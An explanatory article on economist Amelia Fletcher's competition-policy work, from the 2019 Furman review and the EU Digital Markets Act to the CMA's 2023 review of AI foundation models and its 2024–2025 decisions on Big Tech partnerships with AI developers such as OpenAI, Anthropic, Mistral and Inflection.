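# Amelia Fletcher on Competition in Foundation Models and Generative AI

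## Fletcher's work on digital platforms and the first worries about AI, 2019 to June 2023

Amelia Fletcher is a British economist who specialises in competition policy, which covers monopolies, mergers and the conduct of powerful firms. She is a professor at the University of East Anglia and a member of its Centre for Competition Policy. Much of her work since 2019 concerns online platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. This work bears on artificial intelligence because several big platform companies also sell the computing power that AI needs, build AI models, and make the phones, browsers and office software people use to access them.

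Fletcher worked as an economic consultant in the 1990s and was chief economist at the Office of Fair Trading, then a UK competition regulator, from 2001 to 2013. From 2016 to 2023 she was a non-executive director of its successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a board role that involves oversight but not day-to-day management. *Amelia Fletcher*, her profile page at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, also lists board seats at two financial regulators and a place on the energy regulator's enforcement panel. In May 2022 CERRE (2022) announced her appointment as a research fellow; she had already worked with it on EU platform law.

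Fletcher has held many posts, so her name is linked to many documents that she did not write alone. Five people signed the 2019 review that argued for new UK rules, and six wrote a 2021 paper on the EU's rules. Only her chapters, interviews and oral evidence show the views she gives when she doesn't need others to agree.

### How AI reaches its users, and where power can arise

A foundation model, such as the model behind a chatbot, is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Making one takes data, a small number of very skilled staff, and compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run it. Chip designers sell to cloud companies, which rent compute to model developers. Other firms build apps on the models, and the apps reach the public through phones, browsers, search engines and workplace software.

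A firm has market power if it can raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. Economists call that power entrenched when rivals and new entrants are unlikely to erode it within a few years. A firm that operates at several stages of supply, such as cloud, models and apps, is vertically integrated, and it can sometimes use its position at one stage to gain an advantage at another.

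A cloud company with its own chatbot may also rent compute to a rival chatbot developer. It could charge the rival more, make it wait for new chips, or refuse to serve it. This is called foreclosure, which means harming rivals by denying or worsening an input or a route to customers that they need. If the rival cannot operate without this supplier, refusal is profitable when the profit from customers who switch to the company's own chatbot exceeds the profit lost on compute. For example, the company might earn £2 on compute for each customer the rival serves and £10 on each customer of its own chatbot. If 30% of the rival's customers switch to that chatbot, the company loses £2 per customer and gains £3 on average. If only 10% switch, it gains £1, so it does better to keep selling.

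The calculation no longer holds if the rival can rent from another cloud. Integration also has benefits, since one firm can design chips, models and apps to work together and needs to take only one profit margin instead of one at each stage. A regulator can therefore conclude little from a company's presence at several stages until it knows what alternatives rivals have and how long any shortage of them will last.

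### The Furman review

In September 2018 the UK government set up the Digital Competition Expert Panel under Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama. Its other members were Fletcher, the economist Diane Coyle, the competition lawyer Philip Marsden and the computer scientist Derek McAuley. Their report, *Unlocking digital competition* (2019), is better known as the Furman review. The panel thought that more competition between digital platforms was possible with the right rules. It disagreed with people who saw the platforms as natural monopolies, like electricity networks, and with those who thought competition was already adequate.

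The Digital Competition Expert Panel started from how concentrated the markets were. Google accounted for over 92% of UK page views that came from a search engine in December 2018, and about a third of UK online shopping transactions went through Amazon. The panel thought this was partly deserved, because large platforms are cheap to run per user and often good. But it also thought that many digital markets "tip", meaning that past a certain size, one firm takes most of the market and keeps it.

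Data was central to the explanation. A search engine with more users sees more queries, uses them to improve its results, and so attracts more users. It also earns more advertising revenue, which it can spend on improving the service. A newcomer has neither the queries nor the revenue. The Digital Competition Expert Panel judged data to be a real barrier to entry, though it admitted that the evidence was mixed. Some studies found that extra data keeps improving predictions, up to a point of diminishing returns, while analysis of Netflix suggested that in some markets the returns fall quickly.

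Network effects work alongside data. A messaging app is worth more to each user when more of their friends are on it, and an app store is worth more to developers when more people shop there. People can switch services or use several at once, but lost histories, incompatible systems and inertia discourage them. Some of these obstacles result from design choices. Email works across providers because it runs on open standards, and the Panel argued that without them it might have looked like a natural monopoly.

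The five largest technology firms had bought more than 400 companies in ten years, and no competition authority had blocked any of the purchases. The Digital Competition Expert Panel thought most of these deals were harmless or useful and a minority were harmful, though it had little direct evidence on digital mergers and relied partly on a study of drug companies. Its table of large deals includes Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for $625 million.

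The Panel also wanted the CMA to consider the size of a merger's potential harm as well as its likelihood, under a "balance of harms" approach. Under the existing test, the CMA could block a deal only if harm to competition was more likely than not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up has a one-in-four chance of becoming a serious rival, that such rivalry would be worth £1 billion to consumers, and that the merger would save £50 million. The expected loss is £250 million, five times the gain, yet the CMA could not block the deal under that test. The change would matter most for young firms with uncertain prospects, such as many AI developers.

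### What the review said about AI

The review treats AI mainly as a reason to doubt that the next wave of technology will unseat today's leaders. In earlier waves, the personal computer weakened IBM and the internet weakened Microsoft, with some help from antitrust cases. But in the introduction, which all five members signed, the Digital Competition Expert Panel wrote that if the next revolution centred on AI and machine learning, the firms best able to exploit it "may well be the existing large companies", because of the importance of data. The panel repeats the point in the first chapter, after warning that nobody can predict future technologies, and gives smart speakers and voice and image recognition as examples.

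Fletcher co-signed that forecast, which rests on the role of data, chiefly data about what people search for, buy and click. Developers of foundation models have drawn heavily on text and images from the public web, which start-ups can also collect. They have also needed enormous amounts of compute, which the Panel said little about. It named cloud computing as a market it had studied less, noted that the same few large companies were the main competitors there, and otherwise treated the cloud as a help to small firms, since renting servers is cheaper than buying them. The forecast could therefore come true because of the need for compute, a reason the Panel did not give.

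Two of the review's lesser points apply better to foundation models. Digital firms often lose money for years and have little to offer lenders as security, so companies that can fund investment from their own profits have an advantage. The Panel had also heard that researchers were leaving universities to work with datasets available only in companies, an early sign of the competition for talent. The review's one recommendation that names AI directly is that the government and the CMA should monitor whether pricing algorithms lead to collusion or to higher prices for vulnerable people.

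### The remedy: tailored rules for a few firms

The Digital Competition Expert Panel proposed a digital markets unit with powers over firms that had "strategic market status" (SMS), meaning lasting market power over a bottleneck that other businesses have to pass through. These firms would follow a code of conduct, for example on giving business users fair access and fair rankings. Where the evidence supported it, the unit could go further and require a firm to let people move their personal data between services, to make its products work with those of other firms (interoperability), or, as the strongest measure, to open some of its data to competitors. Some who gave evidence wanted large historical datasets opened so that others could train their own tools, but the Panel urged particular caution because forced sharing could weaken the incentive to collect data.

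Fletcher also argued for regulation in her own right. In an interview with the Society of Professional Economists that cites search figures for February 2021, she attributed concentration to mergers, network effects and economies of scale. She said users give up their attention and data in exchange for free services, with little real choice.

### Fletcher and the EU's Digital Markets Act

In December 2020 the European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that would set standing obligations for large platforms the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". A month later Fletcher and five other academics assessed the draft for CERRE in *The European proposal for a Digital Markets Act* (de Streel, Liebhaberg and colleagues, 2021). They supported its direction but wanted it to be considerably more flexible.

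Their first worry was how the Commission would choose gatekeepers. Under the draft, it would presume a firm was a gatekeeper if it had yearly turnover in Europe of at least €6.5 billion or a market value of at least €65 billion, and its service had more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The firm could try to rebut the presumption. De Streel and colleagues accepted this as a way to speed up the process and make companies disclose what they know, but argued that size is a poor guide to gatekeeper power, which depends more on whether users can switch or use several platforms at once. They would have preferred an extra test to identify firms that control several linked services. The Commission had considered a stricter version that would have covered an estimated five to seven firms, instead of 10 to 15.

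De Streel and colleagues were also troubled by the draft's obligations, which comprised a list of seven detailed rules and another of 11 that the Commission might need to specify further. Both lists applied to every gatekeeper, whatever its business model. They wanted a very short list of outright bans on conduct that is always harmful. For everything else, they wanted the Commission to fit the measures to the firm, and the firm to be able to argue that its conduct does no damage. They also thought the draft rules would adapt too slowly to changes in technology.

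That last criticism has some force for AI. The draft applied to a closed list of services, which included cloud computing, search engines and operating systems but had no category for AI models. Adding a new kind of service would take new legislation. But the draft did let the Commission apply some of the obligations to an "emerging" gatekeeper, one whose position was not yet entrenched but foreseeably would be, before the market tipped.

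The DMA became law in 2022. When Fletcher joined CERRE that year, she said that "the journey towards effective implementation is only just starting". Her next contribution was a chapter on switching tools and choice screens in CERRE's *Effective and Proportionate Implementation of the DMA* (2023), a collection of nine papers. A choice screen asks users to pick, say, a search engine, instead of the phone coming with one already set. Fletcher went through the relevant provisions one by one and stressed how hard it is for any rule to change what users do. Other academics wrote the chapters on data access, interoperability and self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own products. Her caution fits her interest in behavioural economics and the Furman review's example of inertia. Google reportedly paid Apple $1 billion to be the default search engine on the iPhone, although users can change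 the default with very little effort.

### Evidence to MPs, 13 June 2023

By 2023 the UK government had turned much of the Furman review into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill. On 13 June Fletcher, Furman and Marsden gave evidence to the committee of MPs examining it. TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2023) contains the full exchange, and Hansard's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill* (2023) contains the official record. Fletcher told the MPs that she also sat on the CMA's board but was there, she believed, "with my academic hat on". Her board seat is relevant because the Bill would give the CMA its new powers.

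She based her case for the Bill on innovation. Firms had told the Furman panel that they needed data, customers, finance and the ability to connect to existing systems, and some said that the biggest platforms made all of this very difficult. Fletcher said the problem was that big technology companies controlled which kinds of innovation they fostered and which they discouraged. This evidence comes from firms that depend on the platforms or compete with them, and so have an interest in the answer. When the Conservative MP Andy Carter asked her to quantify the benefit to the UK, Fletcher said that she knew of no specific work on it and suspected that most estimates would be "pretty back-of-the-envelope".

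Kevin Hollinrake, a business minister, put to her Amazon's objection that the Bill would stop it from innovating and would have prevented its shops without checkout staff. Fletcher replied that Amazon would have to be more precise. She said the Bill covered only the very biggest platforms, and only the parts of their business where they had entrenched market power, so as far as she knew it would not stop Amazon opening such shops. Her reply deals with the example well, but it leaves open whether rules on Amazon's online marketplace, where its position is strong, might discourage the company from investing in it.

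Hollinrake also asked about a provision requiring the CMA to look five years ahead when it decides whether market power is entrenched. Fletcher defended its purpose, saying that the measures are intrusive and a regulator should want them only for power that will last. Marsden found five years a bit too long and feared that companies would overwhelm the CMA with evidence of how fast everything was changing. His worry seems especially relevant to AI, where a five-year forecast is close to guesswork.

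Fletcher compared the Bill with the DMA more than once, and much of what she said matches the 2021 paper. She said the EU had "made it easier for itself" by using numerical thresholds, but that this made its regime somewhat less proportionate and less well tailored. The two designs differ roughly as follows.

| | UK Bill, June 2023 | EU Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms | Those with entrenched market power in a digital activity, after a CMA investigation | Those above size thresholds, unless they rebut the presumption |
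| Conduct rules | Requirements that the CMA fits to each firm, on fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency | Obligations in the law itself, for all gatekeepers |
| Interoperability and data access | Separate "pro-competition interventions", each with its own evidence | Fairly widespread duties in the law |
| Appeals | Judicial review | Appeal on the substance |

Fletcher conceded that the tailored rules of the British approach were "slightly harder to actually make stick", and that there was a real risk of cases becoming as slow and burdensome as those under ordinary competition law. She therefore strongly supported limiting appeals to judicial review, in which a court asks whether the regulator acted lawfully, fairly and reasonably. She thought that a full merits appeal, in which the court can reconsider the decision itself, would make the regime unworkable. She had a similar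 concern about the exemption for conduct that benefits customers, where she thought changes that looked tiny could undo the balance.

Together, though, tailored rules and limited appeals leave a great deal to the CMA's judgement. Jerome Mayhew, another Conservative MP, asked whether Parliament was passing too much to an arm's-length body whose decisions were bound to be political. Fletcher said she could see why people worried about discretion, but replied that the CMA takes its responsibilities seriously, that it answers to the government on strategy though not on individual cases, and that judicial review "is not a walk in the park". She added that too much political intervention could undermine the legal certainty that investors need. Because she was a member of the CMA's board, her assurance about its conduct is harder to weigh than her point about investors, which doesn't depend on who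 makes it.

She also expected rules in one country to affect others. A company can easily change its terms and conditions for the UK alone, but it is harder to design a system with different interoperability standards in different places, so some firms may adopt one standard everywhere.

Furman brought up AI when the Labour MP Seema Malhotra asked whether the Bill struck the right balance. He recalled that four years earlier the panel had expected AI and machine learning to be the next big thing. It had been "very worried" that AI's need for large amounts of data would entrench the existing giants, whereas earlier waves of technology had displaced incumbents. He said this fear was now "largely playing out", citing Google, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft's role in OpenAI. Fletcher had signed the 2019 forecast, but the judgement that it was coming true was Furman's, and she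 did not mention AI in her own answers.

OpenAI is an awkward example for him. It was a young company with no search engine or social network to supply it with user data, yet it got ahead of Google with a popular chatbot. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents' data would keep newcomers out. OpenAI did lack money and compute, and it got both from Microsoft. If the case supports the worry about entrenchment, it is because OpenAI needed an incumbent's cloud and finance. The CMA, with Fletcher still on its board, had opened a review of foundation models the month before.

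## The CMA's review of foundation models and Fletcher's place on its board, 2023

The CMA opened its review on 4 May 2023, after a government white paper in March had asked regulators how they could support AI in their own fields. It took responses until 2 June, heard from more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others, and published its report on 18 September. The CMA (2023) noted that foundation models had already been a priority in its 2022 scan of coming technologies.

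The CMA said it wanted an "early understanding" of these markets and a set of principles to guide them, and it was not investigating any company. In *AI Foundation Models* (2023), it counted about 160 models, but it did not define markets in the legal sense and found no systematic figures on users or revenue that would identify the leaders. It could describe what a developer needs and what might go wrong, but it therefore had no basis for finding that any firm had market power in foundation models.

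### Compute

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, to improve its outputs. For a large model, this takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running side by side for weeks. The CMA collected public figures and outside estimates for several models, including these three.

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Training time | Estimated compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 1,024 (estimate) | 34 days (estimate) | $1.3 million |
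| LLaMA (Meta) | 65 billion | 2,048 | 21 days | $4 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 4,480 | 90 days | $100 million |

The cost estimates are very rough. Dividing each by the number of chip-hours gives about $1.60 an hour for GPT-3, $3.90 for LLaMA and $10.30 for Megatron-Turing, although all three rows refer to the same chip, Nvidia's A100. The estimates must rest on different assumptions, and the true gap between the cheapest and most expensive models is probably smaller than it looks. Still, OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4, its best model at the time.

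The cost of training a model rises quickly with its size, because the number of calculations is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Research that the CMA cited found that parameters and data should increase in proportion, so a model twice as large needs about twice the data and four times the calculations. The same research was somewhat encouraging for smaller developers, since a model with 70 billion parameters and more training data outperformed one with 280 billion.

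Chips were scarce in 2023. Nvidia was the main supplier, probably in part because it had long made its chips work well with the software that AI researchers use. Google designed its own chips but offered them only through its cloud. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were at various stages of developing theirs.

Most developers cannot afford to build a data centre, so they rent from a cloud company. Some people told the CMA that developers with a cloud partnership were more likely to get the compute they needed, and that larger companies were "first in line" even though start-ups could receive free credits. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had provisionally found that customers struggle to switch between clouds, and it was considering whether to ask the CMA to investigate.

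The CMA expected competition to work if all developers could get compute on fair commercial terms, without undue restrictions. Competition would also benefit if smaller, cheaper models proved good enough for many uses. The danger was that models would keep growing until only the richest firms, or those with a cloud company as a partner, could build competitive ones. The CMA's evidence on access consisted largely of a general shortage and complaints about waiting for compute. A shortage hurts every developer, but it becomes foreclosure when a cloud company with its own models uses it to hold back a rival. The CMA had not established that this was happening.

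### Data

The Furman review had expected data to protect the incumbents. The CMA found mixed evidence of this, partly because developers use different data at different stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text or images. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it with a much smaller, more carefully chosen set, for example to make its answers more helpful or teach it about law.

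Newcomers could pre-train models on much the same public data as everyone else. LLaMA, GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the start-up Stability AI, were all trained entirely on freely available data. But the CMA cited a forecast that developers could use up high-quality public text within three years. Some developers told it that new web data was already adding less, because so much of it was repetitive or poor. Reddit, Twitter and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow were also raising prices for their data.

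Those three years have passed, and models have kept improving despite the end of fresh public text. The remaining question for competition is whether smaller developers can afford whatever replaces that text.

Search engines may have an advantage even with public data. Website owners who want to appear in search results seldom block a search engine's crawler, and a search index already separates useful pages from junk. One respondent estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to the same standard would cost tens of millions of dollars. Others thought free web collections were about as useful, and pointed out that developers had built strong models without an index. The estimated cost would be serious for a new company, though it is small compared with the $1.5 billion that the AI developer Anthropic had raised by then.

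The CMA also asked whether developers could use existing models to generate text for training new ones. This synthetic data is cheap and avoids some copyright problems, but two studies had found that defects in it can build up from one model to the next until the damage is irreversible, which researchers call "model collapse". The CMA did not think developers could rely on synthetic data as a full substitute.

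User feedback is the kind of data most likely to make a market tip. Ratings and conversations can improve a chatbot, much as queries improve a search engine. This feedback loop was slow in 2023, because developers had to review feedback by hand and updated their models only occasionally. Start-ups could also buy examples and ratings from specialist suppliers, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars. However, one company with a large user base told the CMA that it had not yet seen diminishing returns from feedback. In the short version of its report, the CMA said tipping would become more likely if firms could feed usage data into their models in real time.

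The CMA listed these feedback loops together with the advantages of moving first. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright thought this was a mistake, because the CMA was concerned about firms that gather data in other markets, regardless of when they enter this one. The distinction affects what a regulator should look for, since a social network that launches a chatbot late may have more useful data than the start-up that launched the first one.

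The CMA thought competition would continue if a range of developers could get the data they needed on reasonable terms. It thought competition would fail if private data became essential but scarce and expensive, because some developers would leave the market and others would depend on a few suppliers.

### Talent and finance

The CMA's full report has about five pages each on data and compute, and about one each on expertise and funding. The CMA accepted that developers need highly skilled scientists and engineers, and that small firms without them would be at a disadvantage. Its condition for talent, as for the other inputs, was access on fair commercial terms. This condition suits chips better than people, because a large company that hires a researcher by offering more money has not restricted anyone's access, yet the start-up that loses the researcher is as badly off as if it had.

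The CMA pointed to start-ups' funding as a reason to doubt that big companies would always outbid them for data. OpenAI had raised $11.3 billion, Anthropic and Inflection AI $1.5 billion each, Cohere $425 million, Adept $415 million and Stability AI $89 million. These figures are approximate, and elsewhere the CMA put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI alone at $13 billion. But OpenAI had raised about three-quarters of the total, and the largest sums tended to come with a link to an incumbent, since each of the three best-funded start-ups had Microsoft, Google or Nvidia among its prominent investors.

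Funding matters more when there are economies of scale. If a model costs $100 million to train, that is $100 per customer with a million customers and $1 with 100 million. The CMA was unsure how strong this effect would be. It expected better results if new entrants could keep challenging the early winners, and worse ones if an early lead became a lasting advantage.

### Open-source models

A developer can avoid most of the cost of pre-training by starting from a model that someone else has released. The CMA mostly used "open-source" for models whose trained parameters anyone can download under a fairly permissive licence. In a count that ignored licences, 68 of its roughly 160 models were open, 60 were available only inside the organisation that made them, and 31 were available with limited access, for example through a paid connection. These totals alone are weak evidence about competition,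 since many of the models were obsolete or had never earned any revenue.

The savings could be very large. After Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, university researchers adapted it into a model, Alpaca, for $600. Within three weeks of the leak, another group had produced Vicuna using ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Its makers estimated that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but they used GPT-4 as the judge and called the test "fun and non-scientific". It was unclear how long others could use this method, because OpenAI's and Google's terms restricted the use of their services to build competing models.

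In the CMA's table of test scores, Meta's Llama 2 had the highest score of the listed open models on MMLU, a set of questions covering 57 subjects. It scored 68.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 and the newer GPT-4 scored 86.4. Llama 2 therefore roughly matched GPT-3.5 but was well behind GPT-4, so it was probably good enough for only some businesses.

Open-source models also left newcomers dependent on whoever paid for the pre-training. The $600 spent on Alpaca paid only for adjusting a model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense. A company may release a model to attract outside developers who improve it, or to increase demand for something else it sells, such as compute. If those reasons weaken, it can keep the next version to itself. Meta already required any service with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence for Llama 2. The CMA wanted a range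 of open and closed models at the frontier.

### Favourable and unfavourable outcomes

In the CMA's favourable scenario, several independent developers compete to produce leading models, some open and some closed, and new firms can get the inputs they need to join them. In the unfavourable one, a handful of firms control the leading models, offer only closed versions, and impose unfair prices and terms. Computer Weekly reported that the CMA, when it published the report, warned of a "real risk" that a few players would come to dominate AI.

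The CMA also looked at the businesses that use foundation models. A firm could build its own model (as the financial data company Bloomberg had done), adapt someone else's, pay for access to one (as the language app Duolingo did), or write an add-on for a service like ChatGPT. Firms said they found it relatively easy to switch between these options. The CMA was more worried that switching could become harder later, as products adapted to their users. An assistant that has learned someone's writing style from years of email is useful, but that person would have to start from scratch with another assistant unless they could take their data with them.

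In online search, for example, chatbots might replace search engines or help small ones compete without large resources. Google might also use the technology to strengthen its position, helped by its web data and its control of default settings. The CMA said it was uncertain which was more likely. It called its scenarios "stylised" and assigned no probabilities to them.

### The proposed principles

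The CMA proposed seven principles:

- Accountability: developers, and firms that use their models, are responsible for what those models tell consumers.
- Access: developers can go on getting the inputs they need, without unnecessary restrictions.
- Diversity: the market keeps a variety of business models, both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses have enough options to decide how they use foundation models.
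- Flexibility: businesses can switch models, or use several, as their needs require.
- Fair dealing: firms avoid anti-competitive conduct, including favouring their own products or selling products together in ways that shut out rivals.
- Transparency: consumers and businesses get enough information about the risks and limits of AI output to make informed choices.

Accountability and transparency came from the part of the report on consumer protection. Models sometimes produce convincing falsehoods, known as hallucinations, and the CMA heard that developers were unlikely ever to eliminate them. Hallucinations are also a competition problem, because a developer gains little by improving accuracy if customers cannot tell an accurate model from an inaccurate one.

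The principles had no legal force of their own. The CMA could act under existing competition and consumer law, and it expected new powers from the Bill that Fletcher had defended before MPs in June. It also warned that heavy regulation could become a barrier to entry, and said that leaving a market alone might be best where competition was working.

The access principle is the hardest to apply because it depends so heavily on what counts as "unnecessary". Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider under an agreement that also brought OpenAI billions of dollars. Exclusivity may have been needed to secure an investment that gave Google a strong new rival, or it may have kept other cloud companies from competing for a major customer. Both could be true, and the principle gives no way to weigh one effect against the other.

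### Too early or too cautious

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF (2023), had raised an objection on 2 June, the last day for responses. It commended the CMA for looking at the possible effects of foundation models, but cautioned that the technology and its market were "still in their infancy and rapidly changing" and compared the review to investigating search. Its argument has some force, because the CMA had no usage data, the prices it had for training a model varied widely, and a model that looked dominant might be obsolete within a year.

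In October the CMA (2023) set out the opposite case in a letter to a House of Lords committee studying language models. It wanted to be "on the front foot" rather than wait for problems and then correct them. The search comparison supports this position as much as it supports the critics'. Google already dominated search by the time the Furman panel examined it, and the panel thought the remedy was a new regulatory regime. An early review that imposes nothing also costs companies much less than early rules would.

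Other critics thought the CMA had been too timid. Cowen, Yakhno and Russell, in *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, called it "optimistically equivocal" about the likelihood of monopoly and said this conflicted with recent evidence. Both their complaint and the think tank's arise because a regulator that reviews a market early will have little evidence and few firm conclusions. The CMA's caution seems right for a review that could not even rank the leading models. But the review would have been more helpful if it had named a measurable sign that the unfavourable scenario was arriving, such as a market share or a waiting time for chips.

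### What Fletcher's board seat involved

Fletcher was a member of the CMA's board throughout the review. The board met on 28 September, ten days after the report came out, and the minutes list her among the nine members present (CMA, 2023). Under the heading "Update on AI Foundation Models", the board discussed the report, how the markets could evolve, the opportunities and risks, and the proposed principles.

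The entry is a single sentence and records no one's views. At the same meeting, the board approved guidance on environmental agreements between companies for publication, but the AI report was already public. The minute therefore does not show whether Fletcher had commented on a draft or agreed with the conclusions. The CMA issued the report in its own name, so it would be wrong to quote it as hers. She does not appear to have commented on it publicly in 2023. The Fletcher who gave evidence on language models to the Lords was Hayley Fletcher, a CMA director.

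Parts of the report resemble work that Amelia Fletcher had signed, notably the Furman panel's proposals on interoperability and on moving personal data between services. But the CMA had spent years preparing to run the regime that grew out of the Furman review, so its staff would have known these ideas well without her prompting.

Fletcher attended her last CMA board meeting on 12 December 2023. Four months later the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that the CMA had been curious when it started its work on foundation models and now had "real concerns".

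## Partnerships and vertical integration between large firms and AI developers, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, four months after Fletcher left its board, the CMA expressed much more concern about foundation models than it had the previous September. It was most worried that a few large technology firms, which already had market power in other digital markets, were becoming active at every stage from compute to apps, partly with their own products and partly through AI partnerships. These partnerships are deals that stop short of a full takeover and often combine investment, cloud supply and distribution.

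The CMA later decided five cases about deals between large firms and AI developers. Fletcher had left the CMA before any of the decisions, so they are not evidence of her views. But they are relevant to the problem of large platforms buying young companies before anyone could tell which would become serious rivals, which she examined with the Furman panel in 2019.

### The April 2024 update

The CMA set out three risks in its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024). Firms that control compute, data or expertise might restrict access to protect themselves from competition. Firms with strong positions in phones, search or office software might use them to limit people's choice of AI services. And partnerships might strengthen or extend large firms' existing market power.

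The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments since 2019 involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. They ranged from Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI to Google's agreement to use Reddit's data and agreements to offer a developer's models through a cloud company's catalogue. The CMA included any relationship that either firm publicly called a partnership or collaboration, and most did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. The count therefore shows how well connected the six firms were, but is little evidence of how much they controlled.

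The CMA's list of warning signs is more useful. The CMA would worry more about a partnership if either partner already had power over a critical input or in a market where people use the models, if the models were highly capable, or if one partner gained influence over the other's decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership showed all of these signs to some degree.

The same report contains evidence of strong competition. Developers had released over 120 models in about six months, and Google and Anthropic both claimed to have beaten GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on a range of tests. Anthropic had money and compute from Amazon and Google, so partnerships may have helped to narrow OpenAI's lead. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, accepted in *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase* that partnerships may be "an essential ingredient for the success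 of independent developers".

### When a cloud company would shut out its partner's rivals

Competition economists usually assess foreclosure by asking whether a firm can shut out rivals, whether it has an incentive to, and how that would affect competition.

A cloud company has the ability to shut out its AI partner's rivals only if they cannot easily get compute elsewhere. This was plausible in early 2024, when buyers reportedly waited up to a year for Nvidia's leading chip. The cloud company has the incentive if it would gain more from shutting a rival out than it would lose in sales. The effect may be small if several strong developers remain, but customers may face higher prices or worse products if the excluded firm was the partner's main competitor.

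A partnership mainly changes a cloud company's incentive to supply its partner's rivals. In an example with invented figures, which is not Fletcher's, a cloud company can refuse to supply compute to a developer that competes with its partner. Refusing would cost the company £10 million in cloud profit and move £24 million of profit from the rival to the partner.

- If the cloud company receives 30% of the partner's profits, it gets back £7.2 million. It ends up £2.8 million worse off, so refusing does not pay.
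- If it owns the partner outright, it gets the full £24 million. It ends up £14 million better off, so refusing does pay.

The break-even share is about 42%, but other terms of the deal can lower it. Suppose the partner has to buy all its compute from the same cloud company, which earns an extra £4 million from supplying the partner's new customers. With a 30% profit share, the cloud company gets back £11.2 million, which makes refusing profitable. A regulator that looked only at the size of the stake would miss this. But the example leaves out the damage to the cloud company's reputation, which might lead other developers to move to a supplier they trusted more.

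Foreclosure can also target rival cloud companies. If the partner's model is so good that they need to offer it, a cloud company might want its partner to withhold it from them. The cloud company would need some influence over the partner's decisions to do this, whereas it can refuse its own compute to anyone without the partner's agreement. UK merger law is concerned with that kind of influence, so it is less suited to a deal that gives a cloud company a large share of the partner's profits, and therefore a reason to harm the partner's rivals, but no influence over the partner.

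### Five decisions under UK merger law

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control is "material influence", which means a firm can affect a company's commercial policy but not decide it. The next level is de facto control, where the firm can in practice decide the policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

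The deal also has to be big enough. In the 2024 cases, either the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million or the two firms together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA considers whether a deal would substantially reduce competition only if the deal passes these tests.

| Deal | Decision | Finding on control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No material influence | Outside merger law |
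| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Microsoft took over part of the business | A merger, but cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Outside merger law because too small |
| Alphabet (Google) and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Outside merger law |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not de facto control | Outside merger law |

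Mistral, a French developer, was the simplest case. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* that the arrangements did not let Microsoft influence Mistral's commercial policy. Microsoft had invested only $16 million, while Mistral had raised about $415 million in a funding round a few months earlier.

Inflection was the only case in which the CMA assessed the effect on competition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of the start-up's staff, including two of its co-founders, and obtained a non-exclusive licence to its technology. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA treated this as a merger because the team could continue its previous work inside Microsoft. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough on its own to count as a merger.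 This makes it harder for a company to avoid merger control by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up.

The CMA also counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. This took the firms' combined share of UK visits to chatbots above 25%. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, accounted for less than five percentage points of that and had not sustained its growth. Competitors did not see its focus on emotional intelligence as much of a threat and could have copied its features. The CMA therefore cleared the deal.

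Anthropic's two deals failed different tests for CMA merger review. Amazon had invested $4 billion and, according to the CMA's *Full text decision*, gained the right to advise Anthropic and be consulted on significant business issues. The CMA considered whether these and other terms gave Amazon material influence, but did not need to decide because, as Silicon Republic reported in *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe*, Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the firms did not reach a 25% share of supply.

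In the Google case the CMA did decide the question of influence, concluding that the evidence "did not indicate that Google has the ability to exercise material influence", as quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation*. The inquiry also showed how little regulators can know about these deals. Some of Google's rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's investment, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Cardell had argued for using merger powers more often because some partnerships were too complex and opaque to understand without them.

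### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA explained that it was too late to review that influence. It had seen no reason to investigate in 2019 because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. It could now act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control of OpenAI.

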